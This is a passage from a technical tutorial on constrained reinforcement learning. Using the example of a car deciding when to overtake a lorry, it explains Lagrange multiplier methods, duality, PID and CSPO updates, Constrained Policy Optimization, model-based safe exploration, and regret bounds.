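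A budget of zero collisions has no margin, because no policy can have fewer. At β = 0 in the running example, every λ from 4 upwards is equally valid, so an algorithm searching for λ may keep increasing it indefinitely. With infinitely many actions, there may be no valid finite λ at all. Suppose an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, earning a reward of √a at a cost of a. A budget of 0 requires a = 0, but for any finite λ, the reward √a exceeds the penalty λa for small enough positive a, so the agent does better by choosing such an a. Slater's condition is a convenient safeguard, but some results do without it. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, approximates problems by ones with finitely many states and needs no such condition.

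### The optimal policy spends the whole budget

In the table, the cost of the best policy equals the budget until β reaches 4, because policies can be mixed. Suppose a policy costs less than β and another policy, which exceeds the budget, earns more. Using the second policy on a small enough share of runs raises the average reward and keeps the average cost within the budget, so the first policy was not optimal. The best policy costs less than the budget only when a larger budget would not increase the reward, as at β = 6, where even overtaking in any gap causes only 4 collisions.

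Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, include the corresponding equation, known as complementary slackness, in a set of conditions that guarantee optimality:

λ(β − J_c) = 0

Either the price is zero or the budget is spent in full.

A person who says that 2 collisions per 100,000 trips would be tolerable usually hopes for fewer, but a car that solves the constrained problem exactly will cause 2 if the extra risk saves any time. On the running example's frontier, going from 1 to 2 collisions saves 40 seconds per trip, but the car would still take the risk to save one second. A generous budget therefore makes the car less careful, even if nobody intended that.

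The average also does not show how the mixture distributes the risk. At β = 2, passengers on a third of trips face a collision rate of 4 per 100,000, twice the budget. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, say that constraints on the expected value are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

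### Dependence on the starting state

An ordinary MDP has a single policy that is optimal from every state. Osogami and Morimura point out that a constrained MDP may not have one, so the best policy can depend on where a run begins.

Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right can only stay there, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. An agent that starts on the left can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The average cost across runs must not exceed 0. If half of the runs start on the left, the agent can move every time, because the runs that start on the right offset the cost. If two thirds start on the left, it can move only half the time, and if all of them do, it can never move. How often the agent should move therefore depends on how many runs start on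 the right, even though the runs are separate.

The same dependence can make a sensible plan look wrong halfway through. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed this with an example that Chong and colleagues restate and analyse. The agent must keep the long-run share of time it spends in bad states to an expected 0.125 or less. From the start, chance sends it with probability 1/2 to a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches a decision point with two options:

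- Option a leads to a region that earns $10 per step.
- Option b leads to a region that earns $20 per step, with 0.1 of the time in bad states.

Choosing b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that started at the decision point would choose b, because 0.1 is within the limit and b gives twice the reward. The plan that is optimal from the start is therefore not optimal from the decision point. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the agent has reached.

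Haviv's result requires that the limit apply to expected long-run frequencies and that the process be multichain, meaning it can settle into separate regions with no way from one to another. Without separate regions, long-run frequencies would not depend on where the process starts. For discounted totals and for trips that end, however, the start matters even without separate regions, as Szepesvári's example shows.

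Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the constraint. The other region uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowance of 0.125, leaving 0.025. Only half of runs reach the decision point, so the limit for each of those runs is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05. Under that tighter limit, a is the right choice. They suspect this would not satisfy Haviv, because the agent at the decision point already knows it has avoided the other region, yet the risk in that region still limits its choices.

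A similar thing can happen to the car. Suppose roadworks send half of all trips over a mountain pass, where 3 collisions per 100,000 trips are unavoidable, and the budget across all trips is still 2 per 100,000. The pass uses 1.5 of that budget, which leaves 0.5 for the other half of the trips, or 1 collision per 100,000 of them. On the ordinary road, the car now takes only long gaps and saves 4 minutes instead of 4.67, because the trips over the pass use most of the shared budget.

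The adjustment can also loosen the limit. Suppose nine trips in ten go by a motorway with 1 collision per 100,000 trips. The rare trips behind the lorry are then allowed (2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 11 collisions per 100,000 trips, and the car overtakes in any gap. Chong and colleagues also warn that the constraint may become unreasonably lax at states the agent seldom reaches.

The right plan depends on whose risk the budget is meant to limit. A fleet operator responsible for total collisions should use the plan made from the start, since collisions on the pass and on the ordinary road count equally. But a passenger on the rare trip behind the lorry has good reason to object to a car that takes any gap because the motorway is safe.

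Haviv's remedy is to constrain each run rather than the average over runs. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studies this problem, requiring the long-run average cost to stay within its limit with probability one. This removes the violation of Bellman's principle, but the requirement is strict. In Haviv's example, no policy could meet it from the start, because half of all runs end in the region with a bad-state share of 0.2 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision-maker can control.

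Another approach still limits the average cost but also gives the agent information about how much of its budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running account of the constraint to the state, and budgeted MDPs make the remaining budget an input to the policy.

### What a single reward cannot express

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that, given the right multiplier λ, the problem can be solved by maximising the single reward r − λc and ignoring the budget. Scalarization means merging several objectives into one number.

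With finitely many states and actions, every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy falls short in the constrained problem, as at β = 2, then any single reward has at least one optimal policy that is wrong for that problem. This applies to any reward that depends only on the current state and action, not just to weighted sums of r and c. If a mixture maximises such a reward, each policy in the mixture maximises it too, so the mixture is never the only optimum.

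Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reach the same conclusion for long-run average rewards. Every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the reward weighted with the best λ, but the set of policies that maximise this weighted reward can be much larger. In their example of a robot that must divide its time between regions, the best weights make all the rewards equal, so the robot cannot use them to decide where to go.

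The failure occurs only when no deterministic policy is optimal. At β = 1, for example, a suitable λ selects the best policy. But deterministic policies are rarely optimal when the budget binds. In the running example, every budget strictly between 0 and 4 except 1 requires a mixture.

The result also holds only if nothing is added to the state. A car that counts its trips could take only long gaps on two trips and any gap on the third, without randomness, and a reward that depended on the count could teach it to do so. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do something similar by adding the multipliers to the state. Each multiplier tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on a requirement, and when the shortfall grows large enough, the robot switches to a different policy. The robot solves the task by switching between policies over time, although none of them solves it alone. The guarantee for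 this method assumes bounded rewards as well as Slater's condition.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis, the claim that one reward signal can express any goal, is limiting for problems that really do have constraints. A designer who knows how much reward a collision should subtract doesn't need a constraint, and adding information to the state often makes a single reward sufficient, but both approaches change the problem the designer started with. *Reward Is Enough For Convex MDPs* extends the negative result to all goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, a class that includes CMDPs. In general, no fixed reward can express these goals. The paper instead treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

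Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why it helps to treat the problem as a game. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does. She should still play at random, because Bob would change his strategy to exploit any other choice. The multiplier λ has Bob's role in a CMDP. If λ is fixed at 2/3, the car gains nothing by mixing. If λ can adjust, it rises when the car takes any gap on every trip and exceeds its budget of 2, and it falls when the car takes only long gaps and uses half the budget. λ stays constant only when the car uses the mixture of two thirds and one third.

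## Learning with a Lagrange multiplier

The price of 2/3 at β = 2 came from a table listing every policy's reward and cost. A learning agent has no such table, so the most common method searches for the price while it trains the policy. It uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − β)

The bracket holds the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. The method repeats three steps:

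1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy. Since λβ is then a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step.
2. Run the policy and measure its cost J_c.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − β), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η (eta) sets how far λ moves.

The multiplier λ therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. This is called a primal-dual method because, in optimisation terms, the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. Andam and colleagues use the same update to set the weight on robustness, which researchers had previously chosen by trying a range of fixed values.

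Training a policy to completion for every new λ would take too long, so most algorithms alternate small changes to the policy with slower changes to λ. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO rates an action by its advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian replaces this with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. This requires only small changes to the code, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

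### Zero duality gap

Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. It is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget, as the previous section showed for several values of λ. Raising λ lowers d(λ) when the best policy at λ is over budget, and lowering λ lowers d(λ) when that policy is under budget, so Step 3 moves downhill on d. Because d is a maximum of straight lines in λ, it is convex and has no false minimum where the search could get stuck.

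The search relies on strong duality, which means there is no gap between the lowest upper bound and the best attainable reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. They assume a discount factor below 1 and allow any rule that assigns action probabilities to states. The proof mixes occupancy measures to show that the reward-cost frontier never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

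The duality gap isn't zero in every related problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst of them. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants one policy to meet its budget in any traffic from light to heavy therefore can't count on a zero gap.

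Neural networks raise a separate problem, because a network of fixed size can't represent every policy. Suppose that for every policy there is some setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest upper bound for the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_r + λB_c) ε/(1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible sizes of the reward and cost at one step, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With both sizes equal to 1, λ = 2/3, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1.67, while returns can be as high as 100.

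That is a small loss, but many networks in use don't satisfy the assumption. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that a typical network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Suppose the car's action were the shortest gap it will accept, with 12 seconds for long gaps, 8 for medium gaps and 4 for any gap. The best mixture at β = 2 uses only 12 and 4. A bell curve with the same mean would centre on about 9 seconds, close to the medium-gap policy that the mixture beats.

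The theory also assumes that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed error of the best policy at every λ, but it doesn't show that training a neural network achieves this. The experiment in the 2019 paper doesn't test this either, because it uses a table of action probabilities. In a small grid, an agent has to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy at each λ. With a single policy gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Merging grid cells into coarser blocks widened the gap, and with very coarse blocks the agent failed to learn the task.

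### A multiplier that does not settle

We run the method on the car behind the lorry, with β = 2, η = 0.25 and λ starting at 0. To avoid practical difficulties, we assume we can find the exact best policy at each λ and calculate its exact cost.

| Round | λ | Best policy | J_c | J_c − β | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Any gap | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Any gap | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Long gaps | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
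| 4 | 0.75 | Long gaps | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Any gap | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Round 5 repeats round 2, so λ cycles through 0.5, 1 and 0.75 forever. The car takes any gap in the first round of each cycle and only long gaps in the other two. Over a cycle, the cost averages 2 and the saving averages 4.67 minutes, which matches the optimum from the linear programme. But no single round produces an optimal policy. Taking any gap has an expected cost of twice the budget, while taking only long gaps uses half the budget and saves 40 seconds less per trip than the optimum.

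The cause is the tie at λ = 2/3, the only value at which the mixture is among the best choices. A smaller step size doesn't improve the policy. With η = 0.025, λ ends up much nearer to 2/3, cycling through 0.65, 0.7 and 0.675, but the car still alternates between the same two policies in the same order. It also spends its first 13 rounds taking any gap while λ climbs to 0.65.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) state in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that this approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data, because the duality gap is zero. The running example contradicts this, since it uses exact averages and still cycles. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues shows that the upper bound d(λ) gets close to the optimum, with an error that shrinks with the step size. In the example, the optimum is 4.67, and d(λ)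 cycles through 5, 5 and 4.75 with the larger step and 4.7, 4.7 and 4.675 with the smaller one. Even when the bound is this close, the policy's expected cost can be double the budget.

### Averages and last iterates

The policy produced in each round is called an iterate. The average over iterates meets the budget in the long run for a simple reason. Each round changes λ by η times the excess cost, or leaves it higher than that when λ would otherwise fall below 0. Adding up K rounds gives

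average excess ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηK)

so the average excess shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded. In the example λ never exceeds 1, and after 100 rounds the average excess is at most 1/(0.25 × 100), or 0.04 collisions per 100,000 trips.

The average reward is less reliable because it depends on the step size. With η = 3, λ jumps from 0 to 6 and back, and the car alternates between taking any gap and following the lorry. Its cost still averages 2, but it saves only 3 minutes per trip.

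To use the average, an operator has to store the policies and pick one at random before each trip, which is awkward with thousands of networks. Averaging λ instead doesn't work, because its mean over the cycle is 0.75, at which the car takes only long gaps. Averaging the weights of two neural networks can give a network that behaves like neither.

Keeping only the last iterate is simpler, but in the example the result depends on when training stops. If it stops at a random round, there is a one-in-three chance that the car has twice the permitted collisions. Keeping the latest policy that met the budget is safer. In the example this is the long-gaps policy, which is the best single policy at β = 1 but not at β = 2.

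Researchers studying last-iterate convergence look for methods whose final policy approaches the solution. A common approach is to add a bonus for randomness, so that the policy shifts gradually as λ changes instead of jumping. Suppose the car chooses each of its four policies with probability proportional to exp(2 × score), where the score is J_r − λJ_c. With the original step of 0.25, λ now settles at about 0.78. The car takes long gaps on 48% of trips, medium gaps on 27% and any gap on 24%, and follows the lorry on almost none. Its cost is 2 and its saving is 4.62 minutes, about 3 seconds short of the optimum. Using exp(10 × score) would cut the shortfall to 1 second, but a step of 0.25 would then be too large and λ would oscillate again.

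The augmented Lagrangian is another method, in which the penalty for an extra unit of cost rises with the excess, as λ + ρ(J_c − β). The constant ρ (rho) sets how steeply the penalty rises and is also the step size for updating λ. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0, a car that can mix its policies accepts more risk until the penalty reaches 2/3, at a cost of 3.33. The update then sets λ to 2/3, and in the second round the mixture with a cost of exactly 2 is the only optimum.

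*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* applies an augmented Lagrangian to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. It attributes the instability of primal-dual methods to the non-convexity of the Lagrangian. Non-convexity may well contribute when the policy is a neural network, but it can't be the only cause, since these methods also cycle on the car's problem, which is linear in the shares of trips.

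### PID control of the multiplier

In real training the policy changes gradually, which adds another source of oscillation. λ accumulates past excesses, so it is still at its peak when the cost comes back down to the budget. This high λ keeps pushing the cost down, well below the budget. λ then takes time to fall, and by the time it has, the cost is over the budget again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to the sum of past errors is an integral controller, and it tends to overshoot. They added the other two terms of a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. With e for the current excess J_c − β, the multiplier becomes

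λ = K_P e + K_I (sum of past e) + K_D (change in e)

with negative values set to 0. The proportional term falls as soon as the excess falls. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it crosses the budget. The method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots that have to avoid hazards.

In the running example, though, PID control could not make the car settle on the mixture, because no value of λ selects it. Later results on larger problems are also mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared PID control with the plain update, both built on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, both had an average return of 2.91. PID control had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of runs had costs of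 at least 83, against 64 for the plain update.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It shows that the plain and PID updates have the form of special cases of this method. Its evidence comes only from simulation.

### Scaling the correction by sensitivity

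A given rise in λ can have very different effects, depending on how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's parameters. Where the cost responds steeply, the policy may overshoot the budget, and where it responds weakly, the policy may stay over budget for a long time. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, short for constraint-sensitive policy optimization, add a term to λ to account for this:

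effective λ = λ + α × max(0, J_c − β)/‖∇J_c‖²

Here ‖∇J_c‖, the steepness, is the rate at which the cost changes when the parameters move in the direction that changes it fastest. To a first approximation, the shortest parameter change that would remove the excess has length (J_c − β)/‖∇J_c‖, and the added term moves the parameters by a fraction α of that length. With an excess of 2 and α = 0.3, the term adds 0.6 to the multiplier where the steepness is 1 and 0.0375 where it is 4. Once the policy is within budget, the term disappears, so the conditions for an optimal solution stay the same.

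Belouadah and colleagues prove that an idealised version approaches a policy that no small change can improve, though it may not be the best policy. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is now the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

CSPO was tested against 11 other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot navigates around hazards, and in five it runs under a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a budget of 25 per run. The table gives final returns on four of the tasks, with costs in brackets.

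| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Ant (running) | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |

On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return than CSPO but went over budget. PID control did well on running tasks but badly on navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, CSPO left nearly 40% of its budget unused, and its return was much lower than the 2,871 reached by FOCOPS, the best method within budget. CSPO's lead was also narrow on some tasks. On PointGoal, APPO, a method with a quadratic penalty, reached 23.1, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with CSPO's.

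CSPO's clearer gain is in how fast it gets back within budget after a violation. On PointGoal this took 3.1 epochs of 20,000 steps on average, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID control. On Ant the averages were 5.2, 14.0 and 8.9 epochs, in the same order. APPO recovered even faster than CSPO on three of the running tasks. Faster recovery doesn't always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same number, about 122, and on PointButton, another navigation task, CSPO had more, with 104 against PPO-Lagrangian's 83.

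The method adds its own hyperparameter, α, for which Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 in navigation and 0.85 in running. They also tried adjusting α to the size of the violation. This kept to the budget about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently achieve a higher return.

### Separate estimates of reward and cost

An agent that learns a single Q-function for the combined reward r − λc faces another delay, because all its Q-values go out of date whenever λ changes. In the running example, the score for taking any gap is 4 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 1, and a neural network would need further training to learn the new score. An agent that stores the reward of 6 and the cost of 4 separately can calculate it immediately as 6 − 4λ. In a longer task, this only partly solves the problem, because Q-values also depend on the agent's later actions, which change with λ too.

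Girstl and colleagues take the separation further with SafeDSR. It learns a successor representation, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state after taking a given action. This is like an occupancy measure that starts from the present. Multiplying the visits by the reward in each state gives the Q-function for reward, and multiplying them by the cost gives the Q-function for cost. In practice, a neural network replaces the list of states with 128 learned features. The agent picks the action with the highest reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate, so λ affects its choices but is not built into what it learns.

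Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simulated maze with one, two or three rooms. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.01 per step, and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in a marked zone, with a budget of 5. They compared SafeDSR with 11 existing algorithms and with their own baseline, SafeDQN, which learns a single Q-function for the combined reward. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The table shows how many training runs reached the goal with a cost of at most 5, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

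| Algorithm | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| TRPO with PID control | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,012 | 4 | 0 |

SafeDSR was the only algorithm that regularly found safe routes through more than one room, although several others beat it in the simplest maze. PPO-Lagrangian reached the goal about 10,000 times in the two-room maze, but its cost at the end of training was about 37, seven times the budget. In the same maze, the PID versions avoided the marked zones so strongly that they hardly ever reached the goal.

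These results are weaker evidence for separate estimates than the table suggests. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for the study but ran the 11 existing algorithms with default settings, which they acknowledge. They describe the form of the Q-function as the main difference between SafeDSR and SafeDQN, but the published settings also list ten network updates per training step for SafeDSR and no such repetition for SafeDQN. With more training, SafeDQN did much better in two rooms. In the three-room maze, SafeDSR ended over budget, with an average cost of 5.8 over the middle half of the seeds and 26 over all ten.

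The measure also differs from the constrained problem because it counts a run only if its cost stays within 5, while a CMDP limits only the average cost. An optimal policy whose average cost equals the budget could exceed 5 on many runs and score poorly.

Separate estimates also help when the cost changes. After training the agent to avoid a diamond-shaped zone, Girstl and colleagues replaced the diamond with a square. Retraining only the parts that predict immediate reward and cost was enough to redirect the agent.

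### How much tuning remains

If λ is updated automatically, the designer doesn't have to choose its final value, but must still choose a starting value and a step size. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent may violate its constraints during training if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too large. Belouadah and colleagues saw both problems when they varied the starting value in PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO reached similar results from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05, but from 0.1 it stayed too cautious and used only part of the budget.

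Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that results depend crucially on λ and that there is little evidence on how well automatic updates work. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments and looked for the largest that kept the final return above 75% of its level at λ = 0. That value was 1 in the simple navigation task DarkRoom (where 3 was already too high), 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant.

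The same paper also updates λ automatically, with a step size and upper limit both taken from that sweep of fixed values. The designer still has to find the right scale for λ by experiment, and each training run with a fixed budget gives a policy for that budget only.

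## Keeping to the budget during training

A policy that is within budget at the end of training may have exceeded it many times earlier in training. With the smaller step size in the previous section, the car took any gap for its first 13 rounds while λ climbed from 0. If each round were 100,000 trips, the car would have about 52 collisions in those rounds, twice the 26 that a budget of β = 2 allows.

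In a simulator, those collisions harm nobody, so only the final policy and the number of runs needed to learn it matter. On the road, every policy the car tries must also be acceptable. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them while staying within the safety limits. Learning from recorded data avoids exploration entirely, but the methods below let the agent act.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

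Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed the first widely used method for keeping each successive policy close to the budget. The method, known as CPO, has to predict what a new policy π will cost before running it. It uses data from the current policy, π_k:

J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + (average cost advantage of π's actions)/(1 − γ)

CPO averages the cost advantage (an action's extra cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian) over the states that π_k visits, and estimates the change in reward in the same way. At the current policy, these estimates have the same value and slope as the true quantities (*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026), so they are accurate for small policy changes. They get worse for larger changes because a different policy visits different states. For example, a car that pulls out more often spends more time facing oncoming traffic, which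 is rare in the old runs.

CPO therefore searches only within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be usable. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two policies' action probabilities, and caps the average divergence at a small number δ. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost, and how reward and cost would change with the network's parameters.
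2. Find the parameter change with the highest estimated reward that stays in the trust region and keeps the estimated cost within β.
3. If no such change exists, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows.
4. Shorten the step if the batch of runs indicates that it would break either limit.

Step 2 also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO calculates a new one for each update, so the multiplier can't lag behind the policy the way it does in the primal-dual method.

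Suppose the car takes any gap on a share p of its trips and only long gaps on the rest, so that J_c = 1 + 3p and J_r = 4 + 2p. It starts at p = 0.1, and for simplicity the trust region lets p change by at most 0.15 per update. The first update raises p to 0.25, at a cost of 1.75. The second could raise it to 0.4 but stops at 1/3, where the cost reaches the budget of 2. The car arrives at the best mixture without exceeding its budget. This example makes CPO look more reliable than it is, because the costs are known exactly and the car chooses only once per trip, so a new policy doesn't lead to unfamiliar states.

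### How far CPO can exceed the budget

Achiam and colleagues prove that if step 2 finds an update and all the averages are exact, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ β + √(2δ) γ ε_c/(1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. In words, the possible excess grows with the size of the step, with how much the new actions change the cost in the worst state, and steeply with how far ahead the agent looks. The bound is often too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100.

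A stricter update would never exceed the budget if the averages were exact and the first policy were within budget. It adds a safety allowance to the estimated cost, and this allowance grows with the new policy's distance from the current one. When γ is close to 1, the allowance is so large that the policy barely changes, so Achiam and colleagues use the trust region instead and accept that the cost may exceed the budget.

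Sampling error weakens the guarantee further, because CPO only estimates J_c. Suppose the car runs 1,000 trips before each update. If none has a collision, the estimated cost is 0 and CPO raises p by the full 0.15. After six such batches, the car takes any gap on every trip, and its expected cost is twice the budget. The chance that all six batches contain no collisions is about 86%. A single collision in a batch, however, raises the estimate to 100 per 100,000 trips, fifty times the budget, and probably triggers a recovery step.

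Achiam and colleagues add to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This leaves some room for error and gives the agent a signal before anything goes wrong. They tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and kept it there. A primal-dual baseline with the same trust region often went over or under the limit. In one task, its cost stayed near the limit until a four-legged robot learned to run, around iteration 350, when the cost spiked. Starting the baseline's multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

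Most of these comparisons used the cost with the added term, which is the cost CPO limits. Without that term, CPO was still close to the limit on the true cost, but less reliably within it. Achiam and colleagues say their method guarantees that constraints are met throughout training, which is true of the stricter update but not of the algorithm they ran. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups CPO with methods that may violate constraints during learning.

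### Checking a policy against many models

Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, learns a dynamics model, which predicts how the state changes after each action. The agent can use this model to simulate a policy before trying it. Because any one model may be wrong, SBSRL tests each policy in many plausible models.

It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for each state and action. The standard deviation shrinks near past data. SBSRL works as follows:

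1. Before learning starts, draw a large number of possible models at random.
2. After each run, adjust these models so that they stay within the range the data still allow.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below a slightly tightened budget in every model.
4. Also require the policy to visit states and actions about which the Gaussian process is uncertain enough. When no safe policy does, drop this requirement and return the best safe policy.

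If there are enough models, at least one is probably very close to the true dynamics. A policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one, and the tightened budget allows for the remaining difference. With high probability, the expected cost under the true dynamics is therefore within β on every run, including the first.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the designer knows a limit on how wrong the initial model can be, and that at least one policy stays within budget, with a margin, under all dynamics this limit allows. The method then stops after finitely many runs with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. The car won't find a good style of overtaking if it can reach it only through dangerous ones.

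With four state variables, an initial error limit of 2 and 95% confidence, the formula for the number of models required gives nearly 9,000, before counting the term for how close the best one must be. For runs of 100 steps with costs of up to 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, the best model must be accurate to 0.000005 everywhere to keep the tightening down to 1. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative and report that far fewer models suffice in practice, but an agent that uses fewer doesn't have the proven guarantee.

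In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limit at every iteration over five random seeds. A version that checked only the average model violated the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than *ActSafe*, which uses its first few runs purely for exploration.

A remote-controlled race car then learned to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Starting from a policy learned from recorded drives, the car improved while staying within the cost limit. A baseline that relied on the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The experiment is evidence of learning on hardware, but it used only three seeds and an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process that the proof requires.

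### Regret and cumulative violation

Theorists measure losses during learning with two running totals, regret and cumulative violation. Regret is the reward lost by not using the best feasible policy, π*, from the start. Over K runs, it is the sum of J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k), where π_k is the policy used in run k. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which these policies exceed the budget. If both totals grow more slowly than K, the average regret and average violation per run shrink towards zero.

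Whether an algorithm keeps to the budget during training depends largely on whether rounds under budget are allowed to offset rounds over it. The table uses the cycle from the previous section, in which λ moves through 0.5, 1 and 0.75 and the best policy saves 4.67 minutes.

| Policy used | Cost above budget | Reward lost (minutes per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 2 | −1.33 |
| Long gaps | −1 | 0.67 |
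| Long gaps | −1 | 0.67 |
| Total with cancellation | 0 | 0 |
| Total of positive entries only | 2 | 1.33 |

The car seems to have learned perfectly if cancellation is allowed, but without it both totals keep rising in every cycle indefinitely. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this oscillation is why earlier proofs for Lagrangian methods needed cancellation.

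The negative entry in the reward column comes from exceeding the budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves, for the simpler problem of repeatedly choosing between controllers, that a policy can beat π* only in rounds when it exceeds the budget, and by at most λ times the excess. In the table, the excess is 2 and λ is 2/3, so the limit is 1.33 minutes, which equals the gain.

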